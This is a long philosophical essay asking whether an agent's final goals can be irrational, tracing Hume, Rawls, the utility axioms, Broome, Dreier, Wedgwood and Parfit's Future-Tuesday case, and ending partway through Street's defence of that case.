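# Can a Rational Agent Be Faulted for Its Goals? Subjectivism and Anti-Realism about Utility Functions

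## What it means to call a goal irrational

David Hume claimed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, "Of the influencing motives of the will") that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ..." This is a claim about practical reason, the use of reflection to decide what to do. Most philosophers accept that an agent can be irrational in how it pursues a goal, but they still disagree about whether having the goal can itself be irrational.

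Hume was making a point about what reason is, not recommending the preference. For Hume, reason works out how ideas relate to one another and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn how much will pay his debts, but the sum would not move him to act if he cared nothing about debts or trade. Beliefs can conflict with reason because they can misrepresent the world. Passions (Hume's word for desires and emotions alike), such as thirst and anger, cannot conflict with reason in this way because they do not represent the world at all. So a passion can be called unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or when the agent picks a means that will not work.

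Right after the finger example, Hume gives two more that get less attention. He writes that it is no more contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is the lesser good for oneself. On this view, a man who knowingly wrecks his own life is no more unreasonable than the man in the finger example, so the passage doesn't defend selfishness, or even prudence.

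### Preferences, utility functions and final goals

The modern way to describe what an agent wants starts with the agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and ranks one thing against another. For example, "Ann prefers tea to coffee" reports a preference, but "Tea is better than coffee" does not, because it doesn't mention anyone who ranks them that way.

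A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so as to represent an agent's preferences. If u is the function, then u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. For the man with the finger, u(scratched finger) might be 0 and u(world destroyed) might be 1. The numbers 5 and 700 would do just as well, because so far they record only an order. (Numbers that also record how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another require preferences over gambles, and a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the conditions.)

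The word "utility" misleads people because it used to mean something else. Nineteenth-century economists largely took it to be a quantity of pleasure, and they said people preferred one thing to another because it would bring them more pleasure. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure this quantity and argued that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preference then became the basic notion, and later theorists constructed utility functions to reflect it.

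An agent maximises utility, in the modern sense, when it brings about the outcome it ranks highest among those it can achieve. The ranking can favour anyone. Suppose an agent's utility function counts only the number of strangers cured of malaria and gives no weight to its own comfort or survival. If its death would cure one more stranger than its life would, it maximises utility by dying. The agent is still "doing what it wants", but that is true of every agent with preferences and does not make any of them selfish.

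An agent wants some things as a means to others. The merchant wants a total in order to pay a debt, and wants to pay the debt in order to go on trading. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Means are easy to criticise because they can fail to achieve their end, as when a bus does not go to the right place or a medicine does not work. Final goals are harder to criticise, especially non-moral goals, which are final goals that give no weight to moral considerations and may be harmless or monstrous.

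### Four complaints under one word

When people call a goal irrational they may have any of four complaints in mind.

1. Incoherence: the goal does not fit the agent's other attitudes.
2. Mistake: the agent has the goal only because of a false belief, a failure of imagination or a piece of bad reasoning, and would lose it on seeing things clearly.
3. Decisive reason: there is decisive reason against having or pursuing the goal, whether or not the agent cares about that reason.
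4. Immorality: the goal is morally wrong.

It is easy to establish one of these and then claim another. Two imaginary agents, one harmless and one about as bad as an agent can be, help to distinguish them.

John Rawls (1999) gives the harmless example in *A Theory of Justice*. He imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee.

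The man who counts grass is not being incoherent. He wants to count grass, needs money to keep doing so, and earns it. He would be incoherent if, for example, he resolved to count the north lawn tomorrow, knew that he must get up early to do it, and did not intend to get up early. But a doctor devoted to curing malaria could make the same mistake, and in neither case would the fault lie in the goal.

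A better guess is that the grass-counter is mistaken, which is also Rawls's first guess. Rawls says we would try out other explanations if we met such a man. Perhaps he acquired an aversion to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. If so, counting is a means of being left alone rather than his final goal, and we could ask whether it is a good means or whether the fear behind it has any basis. Rawls's account of a person's good allows for this sort of correction, because it depends on the plan of life the person would choose after full deliberation, with the future accurately foreseen and adequately imagined. Philosophers use the term idealisation for the general method of replacing the desires an agent actually has with those it would have if it were informed, imaginative and reasoning well.

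Suppose that the grass-counter passes, that it is his nature to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, and that there is no feasible way to change him. Rawls concludes that a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass, and that counting grass is good for him. This conclusion depends heavily on the last two conditions, so it does not extend to a man who could learn to love chess and would be glad afterwards that he had. Rawls thinks that people in general enjoy exercising their more complex abilities, and he uses the grass-counter, a case he calls fanciful, to show that his definition of a person's good would survive even if that generalisation failed.

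The remaining questions are whether the man has decisive reason to do something else and whether his goal is immoral. Someone who thinks that some activities are worth more than others, whatever anyone wants, can say that he has more reason to do almost anything else. Rawls's verdict does not rule this out, because it concerns what is good for the man, which may not settle what he has most reason to do. Someone who thinks that all reasons come from the agent's own desires will answer that he has no such reason, because all he wants is to count blades of grass. There is little moral objection to his goal, since he cheats and hurts nobody, though a strict moralist might complain that he could put his mathematics to better use.

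Suppose an agent's only final goal is that other people suffer, so its utility function increases with the amount of suffering in the world. This function is no harder to write down than the malaria function, and an agent can pursue this goal with perfect consistency.

The complaint of incoherence does little to show that a goal is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to murder Jay as violently as she can, and she thinks that nothing would be more violent than using a cleaver, yet she does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational because her intentions do not fit with her belief. She could fix this by giving up the murder, but also by deciding to use the cleaver. The complaint would then no longer apply, even though she would still have the same goal.

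The agent also may not have made a mistake. Some cruel people falsely believe that their victims deserve it, or have never pictured what the victims go through, and better information might change them. But an agent that wants suffering for its own sake has to know what suffering is, and may want a vivid picture of it. Rawls describes a similar character, the evil man, who delights in the humiliation of those under him and wants them to recognise him as its author. Rawls distinguishes him from the unjust man, who seizes excessive power for the sake of wealth or security, and the bad man, who enjoys mastery and acclaim. Those two want too much of things that are legitimate within limits, while the evil man knowingly wants the wrong itself.

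The agent is obviously immoral. But to call anyone evil, Rawls needs his full theory of the good, which adds principles of justice to his account of rational plans, the thin theory. So the remaining question is whether other people's agony gives this agent decisive reason to stop, given that it sees the agony clearly and likes it.

### Coherence and reasons

Many philosophers now distinguish two kinds of rationality. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own attitudes, such as having transitive preferences (ranking A above C if one ranks A above B and B above C) and taking the means to one's ends. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are. Someone can bet their life savings on a horse without being incoherent. If the bet is still irrational, that is because there are strong reasons against it.

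We can spot a structural fault in someone's attitudes without knowing which attitude is the bad one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he cannot sensibly keep both. This test is useful among people who disagree about values because it depends mostly on how attitudes fit together rather than on their content. For the same reason, it seems poorly suited to condemning a goal for its content.

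Some philosophers, John Broome among them, use the word "rationality" only for coherence. In one argument for this usage, Lois is about to eat fish that contains salmonella, and she has no way of knowing it. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, yet nobody would call her irrational for eating it, so rationality seems to depend only on what is in her mind. The usual reply is that substantive rationality concerns only the reasons that an agent's evidence makes available. Whichever side is right, the example does not help to defend the agent that wants suffering, because that agent knows all about the pain and so does not share Lois's ignorance.

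This dispute is partly about the word "rational". Philosophers who reserve it for coherence do not deny that there can be decisive reason against a goal. They would say that an agent with such a goal is doing what it ought not to do, but they would not call the agent irrational. Nobody should treat coherence and responsiveness to reasons as interchangeable. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue in *Which Reasons?* that structural rationality is not responsiveness to reasons of any kind. If they are right, a perfectly coherent agent may still have ignored its reasons.

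The narrow usage has far fewer supporters when the subject is belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is orthodox among epistemologists that people who fail to respond to their evidence are to that extent irrational, however consistent their beliefs are. By that standard, a consistent astrologer is still irrational. Hume's argument is the obstacle to saying the same of a consistent sadist. Evidence about the stars can count against the astrologer's beliefs, but a final goal does not describe anything, so anyone who wants to treat goals like beliefs needs to say what plays the part of the evidence.

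### Whether morality is true and whether it binds

Subjectivism about reasons, also called the Humean view, says that an agent's reasons for action all derive from its own desires or other pro-attitudes (attitudes of being in favour of something). Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, illustrate the view's appeal with two people, one who loves dancing and one who detests it, who seem to have different reasons when the music starts. Objectivism about reasons says that some reasons hold whatever the agent wants. An objectivist can accept that reasons depend on desires in the dancing case but deny that all reasons do.

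People also use "subjectivism" for a different view, that moral truth depends on attitudes. For instance, cruelty would be wrong because the speaker or the speaker's society disapproves of it. A person can hold either view without the other.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. On this view, torturing people for fun would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. Moral anti-realists deny that any moral claim is true in this way. Some think moral claims express feelings, others think they are all false, and others think their truth depends on what people approve of.

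Morality has rational authority if every agent has reason to comply with it, whatever that agent wants. According to Wallace and Kiesewetter, whether moral norms have this authority, and under what conditions, is a defining question of moral philosophy. Moral rationalists say that moral norms do have it. They hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so anyone who knowingly ignores them is to that extent irrational. The test case is the amoralist, an agent that understands moral claims but is unmoved by them.

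Realism about morality can be coherently combined with the view that moral judgments don't give everyone reasons to act, even if that combination is wrong. Philippa Foot is the standard example of someone who held both. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), she took the criteria of right and wrong to be objective but thought that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent wants. She concluded that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules is a villain but is not inconsistent. Foot later came to think that her desire-based theory of reasons was the error. In a passage that the forum thread *Furthering Philippa Foot* reproduces, she agreed with critics who said that she had kept subjectivity out of morality only to let it back in at the level of rationality.

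An anti-realist can still condemn people who care nothing for morality. Hume, on the usual reading, is an example. He traced morality to sentiment, and held that a vice is a quality that arouses disapproval in those who contemplate it. *Moral Motivation* quotes a later line from the *Treatise*, in which he says that actions can deserve praise or blame but cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. Someone who thinks this can condemn the agent that wants suffering as harshly as any realist does, and can try to stop it, but cannot also claim that the agent has made an error of reasoning.

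Brink (1992) describes the conflict between these commitments in *A puzzle about the rational authority of morality*. He sets out four claims that each look plausible but cannot all be true: (1) moral requirements apply to agents whatever their aims or interests; (2) moral requirements give agents reasons to act; (3) an agent's reasons depend on its aims or interests; and (4) no aim or interest of an agent has any necessary connection with acting for the sake of others. By the first three claims, the agent that wants suffering is forbidden to torture, so it has a reason not to, and something in its aims or interests must supply that reason. By the fourth, there may be nothing there that does. Foot (1972) rejected the claim that moral requirements always supply reasons. An objectivist rejects the claim that reasons depend on the agent's aims or interests. A relativist might say that the prohibition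 never applied to this agent. The remaining option is to argue that every agent, including this one, has some aim or interest that ties it to other people.

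## What the axioms of utility theory require of preferences

Coherence would be the easiest place to find such a tie. Decision theorists hold that a rational agent's preferences must be coherent, whatever its goals. If coherence required the agent to give some weight to other people, then the agent that wants suffering would be irrational by a standard that most of Hume's followers accept.

Hume's followers don't expect this to happen. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, uses the word "Humean" for someone who believes that no preference can be irrational. An extreme Humean leaves it at that. A moderate Humean adds that some preferences are irrational to hold together, although each is fine by itself. Moderates accept the link between preferences about means and preferences about ends, which Hume himself recognised, and also the consistency conditions that decision theorists lay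 down as axioms. (Hume may not have wanted the second part. Diaye and Lapidus (2005), in *A Humean Theory of Choice of which Rationality May Be One Consequence*, read him as treating transitive preferences as a result of deciding, not as something an agent has beforehand.)

### Four axioms and a theorem

The standard axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s. They concern preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery in which one probability is 1. For any lotteries A, B and C:

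1. Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (and the same goes for indifference).
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between getting B for certain and getting A with probability p and C otherwise.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any p above zero.

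Suppose a nurse's patient may recover, stay ill or die, and she prefers these outcomes in that order. Continuity requires that, at some chance of recovery, she is indifferent between leaving the patient ill and an operation that will result in either recovery or death. Independence requires that if she prefers one drug to another, she still prefers it when a coin toss will decide whether the patient gets the chosen drug or goes to a different hospital instead.

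Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

We can find u by setting the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p whose existence continuity guarantees. If the nurse is indifferent between leaving the patient ill and an operation with a 40% chance of recovery and a 60% chance of death, then illness has a utility of 0.4 for her.

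The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any number b and any positive number a, and no other function represents them in this way. Mathematicians say that u is unique up to positive affine transformation. Temperature scales are similar, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree. So 0.4 has meaning only relative to the chosen 0 and 1, but ratios between differences in utility are the same on every scale. For this nurse, the step from death to illness is two thirds the size of the step from illness to recovery.

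Textbooks often explain all this with sums of money, but Morris and Ripstein point out in *Practical Rationality and Preference* that the theory applies equally well to someone who wants to found just institutions.

### The nurse and her opposite

Suppose a surgeon offers the nurse's patient an operation with a 50% chance of recovery and a 50% chance of death. The operation's expected utility for the nurse is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Leaving the patient ill has a utility of 0.4 for her, so she accepts the operation.

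The nurse on the next shift wants patients to do badly. He knows as much medicine as she does but has the reverse of her preferences, so his utilities are 0 for recovery, 0.6 for illness and 1 for death. For him, the operation has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for illness, so he refuses. He would like the patient to die, but not enough to accept a 50% chance of recovery.

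| | Recovery | Illness | Death | Operation with 50% chance of recovery | Operation with 30% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5: accepts | 0.3: refuses |
| Her opposite | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5: refuses | 0.7: accepts |

A colleague who saw only the first refusal might think he was cautious. A kind nurse who assigned utilities of 1 to recovery, 0.6 to illness and 0 to death would also have refused that operation. His choice about the second operation distinguishes him from the kind nurse, because he accepts it only once the odds of recovery are bad enough.

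He satisfies every axiom that she does, whatever the particular numbers. If an agent satisfies all four axioms, so does a second agent that prefers B to A whenever the first prefers A to B, and is indifferent whenever the first is.

The second agent can still compare every pair of lotteries, so its preferences are complete. They are also transitive, because reversing a ranking that has no cycles doesn't create any. Continuity holds because any mixture of A and C that the first agent finds exactly as good as B is also exactly as good as B to the second. Independence holds because if mixing in a third lottery never changes the first agent's order, it never changes the reverse of that order.

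If u represents the first agent's preferences, −u represents the second's. The malicious nurse's figures are −u plus 1, which keeps them between 0 and 1. Multiplying u by −1 changes the preferences and not just the scale, because rescaling allows only positive multipliers.

Any assignment of utilities to recovery, illness and death, not just the reversed one, gives preferences that satisfy all four axioms, provided the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. An agent can coherently care only about the patient's recovery, only about the patient's death, or only about the colour of the patient's pyjamas.

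The axioms do exclude some moral outlooks, though not the ones we might have hoped for. A nurse who wants her patient to recover, but who refuses every operation that carries any risk of death, however tiny, violates continuity. She prefers recovery to illness, but she prefers illness to any gamble between recovery and death, so no such gamble is exactly as good to her as illness. Continuity therefore excludes the preferences of some scrupulous people while allowing those of the malicious nurse, though it also excludes those of a sadist with absolute priorities.

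The malicious nurse's goal could still be wrong in some other way. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, points out that someone can take decision theory to be entirely about means and still believe there are rational requirements on ends. Such requirements would lie outside decision theory. The reversal argument shows that they cannot come from these four axioms.

### Whether everyone has to obey the axioms

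The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a dealer's shop with A. She trades A and 10 cents for C, then C and 10 cents for B, then B and 10 cents for A. She now has A again and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

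The argument assumes that we can combine stamps with money, and that a swap she prefers is always worth some further sum to her, however much she has already paid. Even if we grant this, the argument does not favour kindness. The malicious nurse also has reason to avoid money pumps, since they would use up money he could spend on doing harm.

Thoma doubts that the argument establishes a requirement on every agent. Instrumental rationality is taking the best means to one's ends, and Thoma thinks defenders of the axioms have used two different standards for what counts as best.

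One standard is the agent's preferences between whole outcomes. By this standard, it is unclear whether the collector lost. She would rather have A and her 30 cents than A without them, but she also preferred the result of every swap to what she had before it. Someone who says that she lost by her own standards is giving one of her preferences priority over three others. Thoma argues that the money pump argument fails on this standard.

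The other standard is the agent's more basic desires for features of outcomes, such as having money or owning a rare stamp. By this standard, the trades went wrong because the collector wanted her money and got nothing for it. But she could prevent this without giving up her cyclical preferences. She could turn down the last swap even though she prefers it, or change one preference until she gets home. Thoma thinks that the basic desires alone don't rule out either option.

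If the collector wants her dispositions to choose to be stable, both over time and from one choice to another, then these evasions frustrate that desire, and she has an instrumental reason to get rid of the cycle. Thoma defends the independence axiom in the same conditional way. For agents without this desire, instrumental rationality is more permissive than decision theorists have assumed.

If Thoma is right, the moderate Humean's consistency conditions also depend on what the agent wants, though the only relevant desire is for steadiness. Nobody is irrational for lacking this desire, and it isn't a moral one, since steady dispositions are also useful to a man planning a long campaign of cruelty. Whether instrumental norms have authority of their own is a further question, which anti-realists also have to face.

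### Maurice's holiday

Moderate Humeans still think that the axioms rule out some combinations of preferences, at least for some agents. Broome argues that they are not entitled to think even this.

His example is Maurice, who is deciding how to spend a holiday. Offered home or Rome, Maurice prefers home. Offered Rome or mountaineering, he prefers Rome. But offered mountaineering or home, he prefers mountaineering. These preferences look cyclic and therefore irrational.

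Maurice can answer that staying at home would make him look like a coward if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome, so he is really ranking four outcomes. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the new order, which has no cycle. From best to worst, it runs: home with Rome turned down, Rome, mountaineering, home with mountaineering turned down.

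Maurice's answer sounds reasonable, but an agent with any cyclic preferences could give the same answer. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. We can describe each outcome partly by what the agent turned down to get it. Then the agent prefers A-instead-of-B to B-instead-of-A, B-instead-of-C to C-instead-of-B, and C-instead-of-A to A-instead-of-C. None of these six outcomes appears in more than one preference. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, so an agent that describes its options this way cannot violate it. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

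The same trick can be applied to independence. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised, with prizes in millions of francs. An agent first chooses between 100 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. It then chooses between an 11% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 500. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 in the second. Independence forbids this combination, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of 100 replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options.

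A defender of the axiom can remove the violation by saying that winning nothing after passing up a guaranteed fortune is "nothing, with regret", which is a different outcome from plain nothing. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, complained that after this move "no longer is zero the same as zero".

The axioms can rule out preferences only if we disregard some differences between outcomes. Broome offers two ways of doing so. The first counts two outcomes as distinct only when some difference between them "makes it rational to have a preference". The second lets agents distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between any two that lack such a difference.

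Suppose Maurice had given a sillier answer, and said that staying at home is better when the place he turned down has a four-letter name. On Broome's first rule, he has drawn a distinction where there is none to draw. On the second, he has drawn a distinction but ought to be indifferent to it. Either way, Maurice has a cycle again or a preference he shouldn't have. (Broome leaves it open whether the original Maurice, with his fear of looking like a coward, is rational.)

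A Humean can't accept these rules. If Maurice cares about four-letter names, that is a preference, and Humeans hold that no preference is irrational by itself. So Broome concludes that the moderate "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". The moderate can let people describe outcomes as they like, which makes any pattern of choices rational, or admit that some differences don't justify a preference, which limits what agents may want.

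This would be an important result, but it would not show that moral preferences are more rational than their opposites. Broome's argument requires only rules about when an agent must be indifferent, and reversing all of an agent's preferences leaves its indifferences unchanged. If u gives two outcomes the same number, so does −u. So if the nurse satisfies Broome's rules, whatever they are, her opposite does too.

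A rule of this kind could seem moral. For example, it might require indifference between two outcomes that differ only in who suffers. An impartial sadist, who wants as much suffering as possible and doesn't mind whose it is, would satisfy this rule.

To show that the malicious nurse is irrational, Broome would need the further claim that when two outcomes differ in a way that matters, rationality requires a particular preference between them. The emptiness problem provides no argument for that claim. But it forces Humeans to admit that rationality can rule out a preference about four-letter names, and they may then find it harder to explain why it could never rule out a preference for death. Derek Parfit's case of Future-Tuesday Indifference raises the same kind of difficulty for Humeans without relying on the axioms.

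### Asking Maurice what he cares about

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, wants decision theory to serve as a theory of practical rationality, and thinks it must play a very large part in any Humean one. His position would therefore be much weaker if the axioms were empty. He replies that Broome has confused a preference we could attribute to Maurice with one that Maurice has.

For any cycle, we can think up a concern that would make sense of it, but a particular agent may not have that concern. Dreier suggests that we ask Maurice whether he cares about how staying at home compares with the mountaineering he turned down. If he does, his preferences are rational. If he hasn't noticed the cycle, or has noticed it and doesn't care, he is irrational, even though we can think up an excuse for him.

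This gives the moderate Humean a way to keep transitivity without judging which concerns are silly. Maurice's preferences pass if he truly cares about four-letter names, but not if he is only using the idea as an excuse. The test draws only on what the agent already cares about, so it brings in moral concerns only if the agent has them.

Broome is still partly right. The choices that Maurice could actually face are between home and Rome, Rome and the mountains, and the mountains and home. On Dreier's view, no pattern in those choices is irrational by itself, since some possible agent would have a concern that explains it. A pattern is irrational only in combination with what the agent does or doesn't care about. Moderates can therefore still claim a constraint on preferences, though a weaker one than they used to claim.

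Mamou objects to the details of Dreier's test, which depends on whether Maurice would prefer home-with-Rome-turned-down to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, but he can imagine it. Mamou invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she always prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome too, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She fails the test because she would choose the mountains over home in any case, yet her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Dreier could widen the test to cover every comparison of this sort, but then agents would have to examine a large number of impossible choices to count as rational.

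This is a good objection to the test, but it doesn't affect Dreier's main idea. Mauricette does care about the difference between going to Rome when staying home was an option and going there when it wasn't.

Mamou also replies to Broome that when decision theorists write down a problem, they assume the description already includes everything the agent cares about. The axioms apply only once the problem is described, so they don't determine whether the description is good. A moderate Humean can therefore accept a rule about how to describe problems, because it isn't a rule about which preferences are rational. Mamou thinks we need a separate theory of how agents represent their choices.

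Whether this limits the content of preferences depends on the separate theory of which differences are relevant. If a difference is relevant when the agent cares about it, Mamou's position is close to Dreier's. If some differences are relevant and others aren't, regardless of what the agent cares about, the theory reintroduces Broome's limit on content.

Baccelli and Mongin find the same ambiguity in Broome's first rule. "Makes it rational to have a preference" can mean that the preference coheres with the agent's other attitudes (the "thin" notion of rationality) or that it is justified (the "thick" notion). Take a guest who picks the middle slice when there are three slices of cake, and the smaller slice when there are two, because it is rude to take the largest. On the thin notion, it is enough that she is following a rule of politeness, while on the thick notion we also have to ask whether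 politeness was appropriate, and perhaps whether it is a good institution at all. Broome's argument is a problem for Humeans only if his rule needs the thick notion. Baccelli and Mongin think that decision theorists mostly use the thin notion, and they themselves prefer the rule that distinguishes outcomes by the agent's actual preferences.

### What a preference is

Finer descriptions also cause trouble for the theorem. The recipe for utilities requires the agent to compare each outcome with lotteries over other outcomes, so we must be able to put home-with-Rome-turned-down into a lottery with mountaineering, or offer it as an alternative to mountaineering. But once mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning down mountaineering as well as Rome, which is a different outcome. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that this is fatal to the view that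 a utility function is just a summary of an agent's preferences, because the lotteries that the proof needs do not exist.

Wedgwood's larger argument is about the Humean claim that rational choices maximise expected utility, where utility measures preference. He considers three candidates for the sort of mental state a preference would have to be.

The first is liking. You might like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, and it isn't irrational to have both of these conflicting feelings. So likings don't have to form a single consistent ranking, and the axioms don't apply to them.

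The second is choice. Preferring one option to another would then mean deciding that, if you treat either as eligible, it will be the first and not the second. Suppose you can't say whether a career in the army or the church would be better, so you treat both as eligible. Then someone offers you a third career, in the army with $500 more in salary. The ordinary army career is no longer eligible, because the better-paid one is preferable, but the church still is. In this sense, you now prefer the church to the ordinary army career, though you didn't before the offer. No fixed pair of numbers for the two careers can represent both attitudes.

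The third candidate is a judgment of value, and here the axioms do hold. Suppose you think an option has a 50% chance of having a value of 0 and a 50% chance of having a value of 10. Your expectation of its goodness is 5. If preferring one option to another means expecting more goodness from it, your preferences will be transitive, because expectations are numbers and numbers have an order. Independence follows as well. But your beliefs about goodness then determine your preferences, and utility adds nothing to the explanation. Wedgwood concludes that rational choices maximise expected goodness, a view he calls neo-Aristotelian.

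The Humean's best answer is that the list is incomplete. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant. Wedgwood replies that Hausman never explains how such an evaluation differs from a value judgment. But the malicious nurse seems to show the difference. He has considered everything that matters to him and ranks the patient's death first, yet he may agree with every other nurse that death is the worst outcome for the patient. Unless we already know that such a man is impossible, we have no reason to treat his ranking as a belief about what is good.

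A Humean could also give up some of the mathematics. Wedgwood points out that the theorem requires an infinite number of preferences, which no human being could have. Some decision theorists already require only that an agent's preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent set, and they accept that many utility functions may then fit the same agent. A Humean can accept this too, because the view that all reasons come from desires does not depend on desires having exact numerical values.

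If Wedgwood is still right, rationality constrains the content of preferences more than any of the other arguments allow. On his account, the malicious nurse is irrational if he believes that recovery would be best and works for death anyway, however consistent his choices are. If he believes that death would be best, he is acting in line with his beliefs, and the question is whether he could have good evidence for them. Goals would then have something that plays the part of evidence, which Hume's argument says they lack, provided that there are truths about goodness for the evidence to bear on. Goodness here means how worth choosing a course of action is, which may not be the same as moral goodness, so someone would still have to argue that curing patients is worth choosing for a nurse who hates them.

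## Coherent preferences that still seem irrational

A critic of the malicious nurse could set aside the theory of goodness and appeal directly to cases. The critic would describe an agent that has no relevant false beliefs, reasons well and has coherent preferences, and ask whether one of its goals still seems irrational. If it does, Hume was wrong to think that a desire can be unreasonable only because of a false belief or a badly chosen means, and so were the moderate Humeans, who added incoherence to his list.

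The Humean claim is that no final goal is irrational, so one convincing counterexample would refute it. But that counterexample might tell us little about other goals, and the best-known one, invented by Derek Parfit, concerns pain and days of the week, not cruelty. Parfit explains his approach in Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995). He believes that there are truths about what we have reason to want, and he thinks it better to defend this view with reasons that are simpler and less controversial than moral ones.

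### Future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday Indifference. The man doesn't care at all about pains and pleasures on future Tuesdays, though when Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone does. He therefore prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

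Parfit rules out the explanations that would make this choice sensible or an ordinary mistake. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, and he agrees that he is the one who will suffer. He also knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar, and he has no other belief that might justify his indifference to that pain.

On any given day, he can also satisfy the axioms of utility theory. Suppose that on a Sunday he scores each possible future by subtracting 1 for every unit of pain, except pain on a Tuesday, which he ignores. An operation with 100 units of pain on Tuesday scores 0, and one with a single unit on Wednesday scores −1, so he picks Tuesday. If he ranks gambles by their expected score, his preferences satisfy all four axioms.

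Parfit still thinks the man is irrational. The greater pain of the Tuesday operation is a reason not to prefer it, and the fact that it will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

Parfit's charge is milder than it sounds, because by "irrational" he means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He also does not consider many odd desires irrational, such as loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk. He calls wanting there to be parsley on the moon, an example from Thomas Nagel, "an excellent whim". He even allows that someone may choose the worse of two pains as a penance, or to toughen himself for later. He objects to caring less about one of two equally bad pains because of the day it falls on.

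Most of us do something a bit like this, since we care more about pain this afternoon than about pain next month. Parfit invents an intermediate case, a man who cares equally about every part of the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks 11 months from now, because half of three is less than two. In the Cogito interview, Parfit says that Future-Tuesday Indifference is like our own bias towards the near, only more obviously arbitrary.

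Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, discusses the man with this indifference while defending the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals. By intelligence, Bostrom means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a man who ignores future Tuesdays could be excellent at all of these. Bostrom therefore takes no position on whether Parfit is right to call him irrational. Even if Parfit is right, it doesn't follow that intelligent agents, human or artificial, are unlikely to have goals like this man's.

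### Imagining the man in detail

The man's preferences are coherent on any given day, but they change at midnight. On Monday he would pay to move a mild operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, even if the move made it agonising. When Tuesday arrives, he starts to care about the pain and would pay to move the operation back to Wednesday or, better still, to the following Tuesday. Someone who thinks rationality requires coherence over time could therefore fault him without criticising the content of any goal. But if Thoma is right about the stamp collector, this complaint may apply only to agents who want their choices to be stable.

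Sharon Street argues in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that the man stops seeming so obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. Richard Chappell describes her defence and replies to it in "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009).

Street considers two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's preferences do change at midnight. His Monday self schemes to make his Tuesday self suffer in order to spare the selves that come after, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the scheme. It is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday. The Monday self may be wronging this other agent, but it isn't clear that he is being irrational.

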